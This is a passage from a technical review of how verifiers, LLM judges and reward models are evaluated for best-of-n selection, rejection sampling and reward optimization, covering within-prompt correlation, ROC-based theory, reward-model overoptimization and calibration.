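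Across all responses, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These figures imply that only about an eighth of the covariance between the two sets came from differences between responses to the same prompt.

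Best-of-4 recovered 21.0% of the available gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. GPT-5 picked the response with the highest reference score on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Landesberg then compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
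| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The global correlation exceeded recovery by 11 to 23 percentage points, while the within-prompt correlation was within 6 points of recovery for every judge. The latter is close to the result for normally distributed scores, where the two are equal. However, the global correlation ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, while the within-prompt correlation swapped two of them. A pooled measure can rank verifiers well if those that are better at judging difficulty are also better at comparing answers. Five judges are too few to show how often this holds.

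The gap was smaller on maths. Landesberg used 512 MATH problems from the data that Frick and colleagues released, each with 32 answers labelled right or wrong. The global correlation was 0.38, the within-problem correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. Differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness, compared with 64% in the example of verifiers A and B. The inflation from pooling therefore depends on how much the policy's success rate varies from problem to problem.

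The main test also mixed responses from different models and system prompts, whereas reranking usually draws all the answers from one policy. In a pilot with four responses per prompt from a single policy, the global correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

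### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in about 67% of same-prompt pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. When GPT-5 scored one response higher, its ranking matched the reference 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half a match lowered that rate to 55.2%. For 99% of 500 sampled prompts, at least two responses tied for the top score, so much of the selection was left to chance.

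The judge used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. Landesberg rounded the scores to a 20-step scale and found no change, but this was a weak test because the scores already took only about 20 values. In a more informative simulation that held noise constant, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. The number of levels alone therefore can't explain most of the loss. A bigger factor is that GPT-5 gave similar responses identical scores.

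Asking the judge to compare two responses avoids most ties. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs, using the same model and still allowing ties. The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs where GPT-5's separate scores were tied but the reference's were not, the direct comparison matched the reference 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish many responses that it had scored equally.

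The 61.2% recovery is for best-of-2, so it should be compared with the recovery from separate scores on the same pairs, not with the 21.0% from the main test, which used four candidates. With two candidates and equal gaps in quality, recovery is one less than twice the tie-aware agreement. Agreement was 60.5% for separate scores and 80.6% for direct comparisons, which gives recoveries of 21% and 61%. With four candidates, the random baseline and the best available response are different, and an agreement of 55.2% was enough for a recovery of 21.0%. The 7,000 pairs also included 500 in which one response was deliberately bad. GPT-5 got nearly all of these right, which raised recovery further.

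Best-of-4 results for pairwise judging are mixed. Landesberg ranked the four responses to each of 3,741 prompts by combining the available comparisons, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost none of the prompts had all six possible comparisons, and Landesberg calls this result exploratory.

In a stricter test with all six comparisons for each prompt, pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% from separate scores and 12.3% from comparisons. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the 40 prompts were either unusual or graded differently. Still, an advantage in choosing between two responses does not guarantee one in choosing among four, which requires combining several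 comparisons that can conflict, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Measures within a problem

Several measures compare only answers to the same problem. In the cable problem, the verifier scored the two correct answers 0.90 and 0.60 and the two wrong ones 0.999 and 0.20.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of problems on which the verifier's highest-scoring answer is the best one. When answers are labeled only right or wrong, any correct answer counts, so top-1 accuracy is the same as best-of-n accuracy. When quality varies by degree, top-1 accuracy treats all misses alike, while recovery depends on how much quality each miss loses. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, picking any of the last three is a miss, but picking the 0.70 answer loses slightly less quality than picking either of the other two.

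Listwise accuracy is the share of problems on which the verifier handles a whole list of answers correctly. When the list has one good response, as in most of RewardBench 2, the verifier must score that response above all the others. A stricter version requires the complete order to be right, so the cable verifier would have to place both correct answers above both wrong ones.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting pairs. It subtracts the number of pairs that they order differently from the number that they order the same way, then divides by the number of pairs. Landesberg used tau-b, which adjusts the divisor for ties:

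τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T_S)(N − T_O)),

where C and D are the numbers of pairs in agreement and disagreement, N is the number of pairs, and T_S and T_O are the numbers tied in the verifier's scores and in the reference labels. The cable problem has six pairs, two of them tied in the labels. The verifier orders two of the remaining four correctly and two incorrectly, so tau is zero. If it had scored the $42 answer 0.0015, all four would be correct, but tau-b would still be only 4 / √(6 × 4), or 0.82. It falls short of 1 because the verifier gives different scores to answers that the reference grader considers equal.

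The tie rate is the share of same-problem pairs with equal scores. It is useful alongside the other measures because agreement on untied pairs can look good even when most pairs are tied.

Even within one problem, a verifier with a higher AUROC can do worse at best-of-n. Suppose there are four correct and four wrong answers. If a verifier ranks one wrong answer first, then all the correct ones, then the other wrong ones, its AUROC is 0.75, but best-of-8 fails. If it ranks one correct answer first, then all the wrong ones, then the other correct ones, its AUROC is only 0.25, but best-of-8 succeeds. Best-of-n depends on the top of the ranking, and a single false acceptance there matters more as n grows. In GRPO, mistakes lower in the ranking matter too.

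A verifier's usefulness in reranking also depends on the selection rule. Zhou and colleagues describe five answers to one question, four of which share the same wrong result. A verifier that scores the correct answer 2 and the others 1 ranks them perfectly, but score-weighted voting still returns the wrong result, by 4 to 2.

### Problems with only right or only wrong answers

If a problem's sampled answers are all right or all wrong, it has no right–wrong pairs, so its within-problem AUROC is undefined and researchers have to leave it out of the average. Counting it as a success or a tie would make the average depend partly on how many such problems the test contains. Including such problems also makes the differences between verifiers in best-of-n look smaller.

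*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) therefore reports best-of-32 results only on problems with both right and wrong answers. The verifier was a language model that estimated how likely a policy's reasoning was, given its answer. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, 3,483 problems qualified. The verifier chose a correct answer on 96.9% of them, compared with 56.1% for a random pick, which closed 93% of the gap between random and perfect selection. On GSM8K, 472 problems qualified, and the figures were 76.5% and 63.8%, which closed 35% of the gap. Majority voting reached 75.4% on the same problems, and Korman attributes the verifier's small lead to noise.

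Lift over a whole test set also counts the other problems, so on GSM8K a lift of 12.7 points on 472 problems becomes about 4.5 points over all 1,319. Recovery stays at 35%, because including the other problems shrinks the actual and the possible gain in the same proportion. Which problems qualify also depends on the policy and the number of samples, so two verifiers can be compared fairly only on the same set of answers.

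Researchers must also choose how to average over the remaining problems. Zhou and colleagues weight each question equally. *LPDS* (2026), which tests models on variations of the same problem templates, weights each template by its number of right–wrong pairs. With 16 answers, a problem with eight right has 64 pairs and a problem with one right has 15, so this method gives more weight to problems of medium difficulty. Selection can improve accuracy more on the harder problem, where a random pick is right only 6% of the time. Neither average therefore replaces a direct measurement of lift.

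### When a pooled measure is appropriate

Some decisions require comparisons between problems. A developer comparing two policies' average performance over many prompts needs average scores that track average quality. Errors in ranking individual responses can cancel out in the averages, and Landesberg considers global correlation often appropriate for this purpose.

Deciding how much computation to spend on each problem also depends on comparisons between problems. Zhou and colleagues used a policy's certainty early in its answers to decide how many answers to draw for each question, then used its certainty near the end to weight the votes. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for majority voting over a fixed 256 answers, and used 17.6% as many tokens. The saving came from information about difficulty, which doesn't help when choosing among a fixed set of answers to one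 question. A rule that accepts any answer scoring above the same threshold on every problem also depends on comparisons between problems, and it needs calibrated scores as well.

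## How false acceptances limit rejection sampling and best-of-n

Accuracy on a fixed test set gives equal weight to rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one. In reranking, rejecting a correct answer mostly means more sampling, since the policy can produce another correct one. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts can become the final result, and further sampling doesn't remove that risk.

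### The limit of rejection sampling

Suppose each answer from the policy is correct with probability p, independently of the others. With probability p·TPR, the answer is correct and the verifier accepts it. With probability (1 − p)·FPR, the answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the policy draws again. A rejection doesn't change the chances on the next draw, so the answer that rejection sampling finally returns is correct with probability

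precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

A larger sampling budget makes an acceptance more likely, but it can't raise precision. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that the policy's answer is correct, p/(1 − p), by TPR/FPR. The example verifier, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, had a precision of 82% when half the answers were correct. Its precision falls to 33% on a problem the policy solves 10% of the time, and to 4% on one it solves 1% of the time. For an accepted answer to a hard problem to be right more often than wrong, the FPR has to be roughly as low as the policy's success rate.

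*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as the verifier's precision minus the policy's accuracy. The paper tests this measure on 144 pairings of 12 language models, each acting both as policy and as verifier. The policy made up to ten attempts per problem, and the last attempt counted if the verifier accepted none. Verifier gain predicted the measured improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three, as one would expect if it is the limit that improvement approaches as attempts increase.

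Lu and colleagues, however, define precision over a whole dataset, and pooling can mislead here too. Consider again a verifier that accepts every answer to an easy problem and none to a hard one. With the earlier success rates of 90% and 10%, its pooled precision is 90% and the policy's accuracy is 50%, so the verifier gain is 40 points but the lift is zero. The formula for precision holds within one problem, so the limit for a set of problems is an average of their separate precisions.

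### Two verifiers with 90% accuracy

Best-of-n with a yes/no verifier picks at random among the answers that the verifier accepts, or among all n if it accepts none. Let a = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR be the share of answers it accepts. The chance that it accepts none of n answers is (1 − a)ⁿ. In that case the pick is a random rejected answer, which is correct with probability p(1 − TPR)/(1 − a). The chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer is therefore

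(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) · precision + (1 − a)ⁿ · p(1 − TPR)/(1 − a).

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks to zero and best-of-n approaches the same limit as rejection sampling.

In this example, a strict verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones, while a lenient verifier accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones. Both are 90% accurate on a test set in which half the answers are correct. The table shows their results on a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time.

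| Answers sampled | Strict (TPR 0.8, FPR 0) | Lenient (TPR 1, FPR 0.2) | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 29.9% | 26.1% | 34.4% |
| 16 | 74.2% | 35.5% | 81.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | 35.7% | 99.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 35.7% | 100% |

The difference is small at four samples and very large at 16. A much less accurate verifier can also overtake the lenient one as the number of samples grows. A verifier that accepts only 30% of correct answers but still no wrong ones has an accuracy of 65% on the balanced test set. Best-of-4 with this verifier is right 17.9% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the lenient verifier, but best-of-16 is right 43.0% of the time, compared with 35.5%. However, rejection sampling needs an average of 33 draws with this verifier, compared with 12.5 for the strict verifier and 3.6 for the lenient one.

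The two 90% figures also depend on the balance of the test set. If a share q of the test answers is correct,

accuracy = q·TPR + (1 − q)·(1 − FPR).

Suppose a strict verifier rejects every wrong answer but also 20% of correct ones, while a lenient verifier accepts every correct answer but also 20% of wrong ones. On a test set where 10% of the answers are correct, the strict verifier is 98% accurate and the lenient one 82%. When 90% are correct, the accuracies are reversed. Even a test set drawn from the policy's own answers can favor the verifier that is worse for best-of-n. On a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, the lenient verifier is 98% accurate and the strict one 82%, but best-of-4 is right 97.8% of the time with the lenient verifier and 99.8% with the strict one.

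### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests are yes/no verifiers that can accept a program containing a bug. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the consequences for repeated sampling, which many researchers then hoped would let weak models match strong ones. The study used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with their original unit tests as the verifier and the much more extensive tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the reference grader. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+.

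Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models failed the extended tests more often, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many of the weaker models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, so no amount of resampling against the original tests could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

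Stroebl and colleagues speculated that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear even if they weren't, because precision falls with the policy's success rate. With the lenient verifier's error rates held fixed, 98% of accepted answers are correct for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, 83% for one that succeeds 50% of the time, and 36% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. To show that weaker models' mistakes are harder to catch, one would have to compare how often each model's *wrong* programs pass. Stroebl and colleagues also traced most of the effect to a subset of tasks with poor tests.

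They then added a penalty for accepted bugs. A correct program that passed earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When a wrong program lost more than 1 point, the best number was sometimes zero.

The number of attempts has a finite optimum because the problems vary in difficulty, even though precision on a single problem doesn't change with more attempts. Suppose the lenient verifier faces equal numbers of problems with success rates of 50% and 10%, and a wrong result loses as many points as a correct one gains. Attempting the easier problems gains points on average, because 83% of acceptances are right, but attempting the harder ones loses points, because only 36% are. The easier problems mostly end in an acceptance within a few draws,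 so later draws increasingly go to the harder ones. The average reward peaks at three attempts, at 0.22 points per problem, and then falls towards 0.19.

The limit follows from the definition of precision, and later theory has extended it to verifiers with continuous scores. It rises with a stronger policy, which raises p, or with better tests, which lower the FPR. People wrote the tests in the 2024 experiment, and Stroebl and colleagues left open whether tests written by language models would behave the same way.

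### The ROC curve

A verifier that returns a score has a different TPR and FPR at every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. If the threshold is above every score, the verifier accepts nothing, which gives the point (0, 0). As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right along the curve until the verifier accepts everything, at (1, 1). The area under the curve is the AUROC.

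With random tie-breaking, a yes/no verifier's ROC curve consists of two straight lines. The strict verifier's curve goes from the origin up to (0, 0.8) and then to (1, 1). The lenient verifier's curve goes from the origin to (0.2, 1) and then across to (1, 1). The area under each curve is 0.9, so AUROC doesn't distinguish the two verifiers, and neither does accuracy on a balanced test set.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that on a single problem the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-n depends only on p and the ROC curve. Write T(F) for the TPR at false-positive rate F, and let

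ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

be the share of answers that score below the corresponding threshold. Then, for n of at least 2,

accuracy of best-of-n = 1 − (1 − p) · n · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF.

The subtracted term is the probability that a wrong answer scores highest. Any of the n answers could be the one that scores highest, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a fraction F of wrong answers would score higher than a given wrong answer, each of the other n − 1 answers scores lower than it with probability ψ(F). For a randomly drawn wrong answer, F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the integral averages over all values of F equally.

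For n = 2, the formula reduces to a gain over a single sample of

p(1 − p)(2·AUROC − 1).

Within-problem AUROC and p together therefore predict best-of-2 accuracy exactly, so the strict and lenient verifiers tie at two samples. At larger n, the factor ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero except at thresholds so high that the verifier accepts only about one answer in n. For best-of-1,000, the result depends mainly on the top-scoring 0.1% of answers, and how well the verifier ranks the rest has almost no effect on which answer it picks.

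In the limit, only the slope of the curve at the origin matters. If the slope is s, both methods converge to an accuracy of

s·p / (s·p + 1 − p).

This is the precision formula with s in place of TPR/FPR. The slope measures how much more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to score near the very top. If a positive share of correct answers score above every wrong one, as with the strict verifier, the limit is 100%.

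An ordinary test set provides little information about this part of the curve. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of the correct answers in a test set and none of the 100 wrong ones. Its true FPR could still be as high as 3%, the 95% upper confidence bound. The limit would then be between 75% and 100% for a policy with a 10% success rate, and between 21% and 100% for a policy with a 1% success rate.

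### Rejection sampling compared with best-of-n

Rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. Dorner and colleagues proved this for a threshold chosen to match the budget, and showed that the advantage disappears as the budget grows. Rejection sampling saves samples by stopping as soon as it finds an answer the verifier accepts. On the 10% problem, it needs 12.5 draws on average with the strict verifier and always ends with a correct answer, while best-of-16 is right 74.2% of the time. However, its running time is unpredictable, it is hard to run in parallel, and someone has to choose the threshold.

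Dorner and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models agreed with the theory. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions, estimated ROC curves from the verifiers' scores, and closely predicted the accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-n. This mainly confirms the algebra, since the same answers supplied both the curves and the simulated results. They also ran both methods on all of GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, where the theorems don't strictly apply because p and the ROC curve differ between problems. Rejection sampling was again ahead at small budgets, and best-of-n caught up at larger ones.

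The theory also applies to reinforcement learning with an accept-or-reject reward and a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal policy approaches the distribution that rejection sampling produces from the starting policy, so its correctness has the same limit. Real training only approximates this ideal, and a policy that learns from many problems at once can also change in ways that rejection sampling on one problem can't reproduce.

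### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Testing a verifier at small n and extending the trend avoids relying on static accuracy, but Dorner and colleagues proved that this can fail completely without further assumptions. For any results observed up to a given n, some verifiers match them arbitrarily closely but have accuracy that approaches 0% as n grows, while for others it approaches 100%. This is possible because results at small n put almost no constraint on the start of the ROC curve, so a hypothetical verifier's curve can have any shape there. If the curve is known to be concave, more sampling can't reduce accuracy, but the limit could still be 100%.

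For example, on answers from the small model Qwen3-1.7B to question 58 of the GSM8K test set, several verifiers gave nearly identical results up to best-of-3 but diverged at higher n. On the full test set, verifiers based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B also performed equally when few answers were sampled, with a clear gap when more were.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but typical verifiers may still behave predictably. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) fitted explicit models of the policy and verifier to small pilot samples, then predicted accuracy at larger budgets. The table compares this method's average error, in percentage points, with that of a simple power-law fit.

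| Setting | Largest budget | Fitted model | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and code, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| HumanEval, original tests | about 128 | 1.69 | 2.13 |
| SWE-bench, language-model verifier with thresholds | 16 | 2.74 | 6.70 |
| SWE-bench, highest verifier score | 16 | 3.28 | 1.58 |

Errors of two or three points are small enough to be useful, but the largest improvement over the power law comes from a simulated verifier, and the form of the fitted model varied from row to row. On SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, the fitted model predicted the results of selecting by highest score less accurately than the power law did. The very top of the ranking matters most for this kind of selection, and the budget in that test went no higher than 16.

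### When stronger selection lowers true quality

In the cases so far, the worst outcome of more sampling has been a plateau in accuracy, but with a continuous score accuracy can also fall. Suppose a policy produces the four answers to the cable problem with equal probability, and the verifier gives its highest score, 0.999, to the wrong answer of $42. Best-of-n is then right only when the sample contains at least one $34 answer and no $42 answer. That happens 50% of the time at n = 1 or 2, 31% at n = 4 and 1% at n = 16. The ROC curve starts out flat because the first answers the verifier accepts as the threshold falls are all wrong. Dorner and colleagues showed that when answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n can get worse with more samples only if the ROC curve is not concave. A yes/no verifier with a positive Youden's J always has a concave curve, so its best-of-n accuracy can plateau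 but can't fall as n grows.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of such a fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used these to train and validate smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the smaller models, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the large model's score.

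True reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising. To compare different amounts of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's. For best-of-n, they computed it as log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gains in true reward followed

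best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at n = 16, for example, the whole gain would be gone by about n = 4,200. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted. That is a successful extrapolation in a well-behaved setting, though it started from budgets much larger than a typical pilot.

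Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand selection equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this. That gives some support to static measures, although loss, unlike accuracy, also depends on how confident the reward model is.

Independent, normally distributed noise would shrink the gain in true reward but never reverse it. The errors in these reward models must therefore have had some other structure, such as a concentration of poor responses among the highest scores. In the later experiments of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, whether the fall appeared depended on the grader.

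Montgomery and colleagues found a related weakness on maths problems. On AIME 2024, best-of-32 reached 79.1%, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 83.4% for plain majority voting. They attribute the shortfall against majority voting to a long tail of wrong answers with high scores. They also tested a rule that averages the verifier's scores for each final result and subtracts a penalty when few answers support it. This reached 85.5%, because a single high-scoring mistake was less likely to be selected.

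### Limits on departing from the policy

Gao and colleagues couldn't find an equally clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Beyond K ≈ log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, further optimization has little reliable information to use. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference, smaller ones trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, but log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain.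 Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Under the proposed law, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The experiments used selection and reweighting of sampled responses, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, instead work out how an imperfect yes/no verifier performs under a limit on departure from the starting policy. They call the limit coverage, β. For each answer, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. The average of this ratio over the new policy's answers must not exceed β, so β = 1 allows no change at all. Within the limit, a sampler that knew which answers were correct could raise the success rate from p to

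p + √(p(1 − p)(β − 1)),

up to a maximum of 100%. A sampler that relies on the verifier falls short of this by the available gain times (1 − αJ), where J is Youden's J and α depends on p, β and the acceptance rate a.

The shortfall goes through three regimes as β increases. When β is below both 1/p and 1/a, αJ equals the correlation between the verdict and correctness, and the sampler obtains that fraction of the available gain. On the problem with a 10% success rate, the fraction is 88% for the strict verifier and 53% for the lenient one. With the lenient verifier, raising β stops helping at 1/a, or about 3.6, because the sampler then returns only answers that the verifier accepts. A perfect sampler could keep improving until β = 10. With the strict verifier, raising β helps until β = 12.5. Once β exceeds both 1/p and 1/a, raising it further makes no difference.

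Experiments with Qwen3 models matched these curves. The method requires an estimate of the acceptance rate, which developers usually don't have in advance, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that wrong estimates changed the results. They recommend forms of rejection sampling when the policy must stay close to its starting point, and best-of-n when it can move further.

In the final regime, the shortfall is (1 − p)(1 − pJ/a), which simplifies to 1 − precision. This plateau depends on Youden's J, the policy's success rate p, and the share a of its answers that the verifier accepts. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the plateau as dictated by J, but the strict and lenient verifiers both have a J of 0.8, and their shortfalls on the same problem are 0 and 64 percentage points, respectively.

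## Which uses need calibrated scores

Many verifiers return a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. If the scores are calibrated, an answer with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being correct. Best-of-n doesn't need calibrated scores because it uses only their order. Calibration matters when a method adds scores together, compares them with a fixed threshold or weighs them against how much harm a mistake would do, because the result then also depends on the size of the scores.

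### Calibration, expected calibration error and the Brier score

A verifier is calibrated if 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers by score into bins, often ten, and find the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The Brier score, which like ECE is better when lower, is the average squared difference between the verifier's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

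Verifier B from the earlier comparison accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. On a test set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, 80% of the answers it accepts and 20% of those it rejects are correct. The table shows the effect of attaching different scores to the same verdicts.

| Score if accepted | Score if rejected | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
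| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Best-of-n makes the same choices after any transformation that keeps the scores in order, even one that ruins calibration, such as dividing calibrated scores by ten. A verifier that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the answers are correct, but it is useless for selection.

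The Brier score penalizes the constant verifier because it also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. However, it rewards separating easy problems from hard ones just as much. Verifier A's verdict depended only on the problem. If it scored every answer to an easy problem 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1, it would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.09. Both figures are at least as good as verifier B's, but A's lift is zero.

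Calibration also depends on which answers the verifier judges. When verifier B gives a score of 0.8, the answer is correct 97% of the time on the easy problems, which the policy solves 90% of the time, and 31% of the time on the hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. In practice, this can happen when a verifier is trained on balanced data. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both policy and verifier, while *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate verifier that writes critiques. Both balance correct and wrong answers in the verifier's training data. When Yang and colleagues trained without balancing, on data where about 75% of the answers were wrong, the verifier learned to reject nearly everything. But scores calibrated on balanced data will be too high for a policy that is usually wrong.

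### A vote that depends on the scale

Suppose two samples give answer X, each with a score of 0.4, and a third gives answer Y with a score of 0.7. Best-of-n picks Y, while score-weighted voting picks X by 0.8 to 0.7. Squaring the scores doesn't change the best-of-n choice, but it switches the vote to Y, by 0.49 to 0.32.

Multiplying all the scores by the same number would not have changed the vote, so voting needs the right ratios between scores but not calibration itself. Adding a constant to every score changes the ratios and moves the result towards a plain majority vote. Yang and colleagues add 0.15 to each score before voting. In the example with squared scores, adding more than 0.17 to each score would return the vote to X.

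Calibration does not guarantee the best vote either. A verifier that scores answers separately can be calibrated on average and still give X and Y probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, which add up to 1.1 even though X and Y can't both be correct. The two X samples are either both right or both wrong, so their scores estimate the same probability, and adding them does not give a probability.

Kim and colleagues compared a small probe with a 7-billion-parameter verifier on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The two had almost the same AUROC (0.884 for the probe and 0.883 for the larger verifier) and similar best-of-64 accuracy (33.4% and 33.9%). The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12 compared with 0.22, and reached higher accuracy with score-weighted voting, 32.1% compared with 29.7%. The pattern was similar on MATH. One would expect these results if voting depends on the scale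 of the scores and best-of-n does not, although the two verifiers also differ in other ways.

Weighted voting can work without calibrated scores. Montgomery and colleagues trained their verifier only to rank answers, but weighting votes by its scores beat plain voting on all four of their test sets, by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. Sareen and colleagues found that an untrained judge did poorly at best-of-n on AIME 2024 but much better at weighted voting, probably because agreement among answers made up for poor scores.

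### What each use requires

| Use | What the scores must get right | Is calibration needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Which answer to a problem comes first | No |
| Score-weighted voting | Ratios between scores for one problem | No, but the scale affects the result |
| Fixed acceptance threshold | Which answers belong above the threshold, on every problem | Only to set the threshold without labelled answers |
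| Stopping early | When an answer is good enough to end sampling | Only to set the threshold without labelled answers |
| Dividing samples among problems | The chance of success on each problem | Yes, to calculate expected gains |
| Abstaining | The chance that the selected answer is correct | Yes, unless labelled answers are available to set the threshold |
| Combining verifiers | A common scale | Helpful, but overlap between errors also matters |
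| RL with group normalization | Relative gaps between scores for one problem | No |
| RL without group normalization | Actual gaps between scores for one problem | No, but the scale affects the updates |

### Best-of-n with a multi-sequence verifier

Kim and colleagues argue that better calibration directly improves best-of-n. Their multi-sequence verifier reads the policy's internal states for all the sampled answers together, so it can use agreement among them. The table shows averages over five random seeds for this verifier, the same design trained on one answer at a time, and the simpler probe.

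| Policy and test | Verifier | AUROC | ECE | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | Probe | 0.967 | 0.048 | 61.2% |
| | Single-answer version | 0.975 | 0.069 | 60.5% |
| | Multi-sequence | 0.990 | 0.037 | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | Probe | 0.953 | 0.063 | 52.2% |
| | Single-answer version | 0.956 | 0.044 | 45.5% |
| | Multi-sequence | 0.986 | 0.064 | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | Probe | 0.786 | 0.098 | 23.9% |
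| | Single-answer version | 0.729 | 0.094 | 16.7% |
| | Multi-sequence | 0.951 | 0.043 | 37.8% |

With Qwen3-1.7B, the verifier with the lowest ECE had the worst best-of-64 result, nearly 7 points behind the probe. The ECE figures are noisy (the probe's ECE varied between seeds by about as much as its average), but they give little reason to think that ECE predicts how well a verifier selects answers. The earlier result in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* supports the same conclusion.

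The multi-sequence verifier had the highest AUROC for all three policies, so better ranking could explain the whole gain. But pooled AUROC doesn't reliably predict which of the other two verifiers does better. The single-answer version had a slightly higher pooled AUROC than the probe for both policies tested on AIME, but the probe did better at best-of-64.

### Thresholds and stopping early

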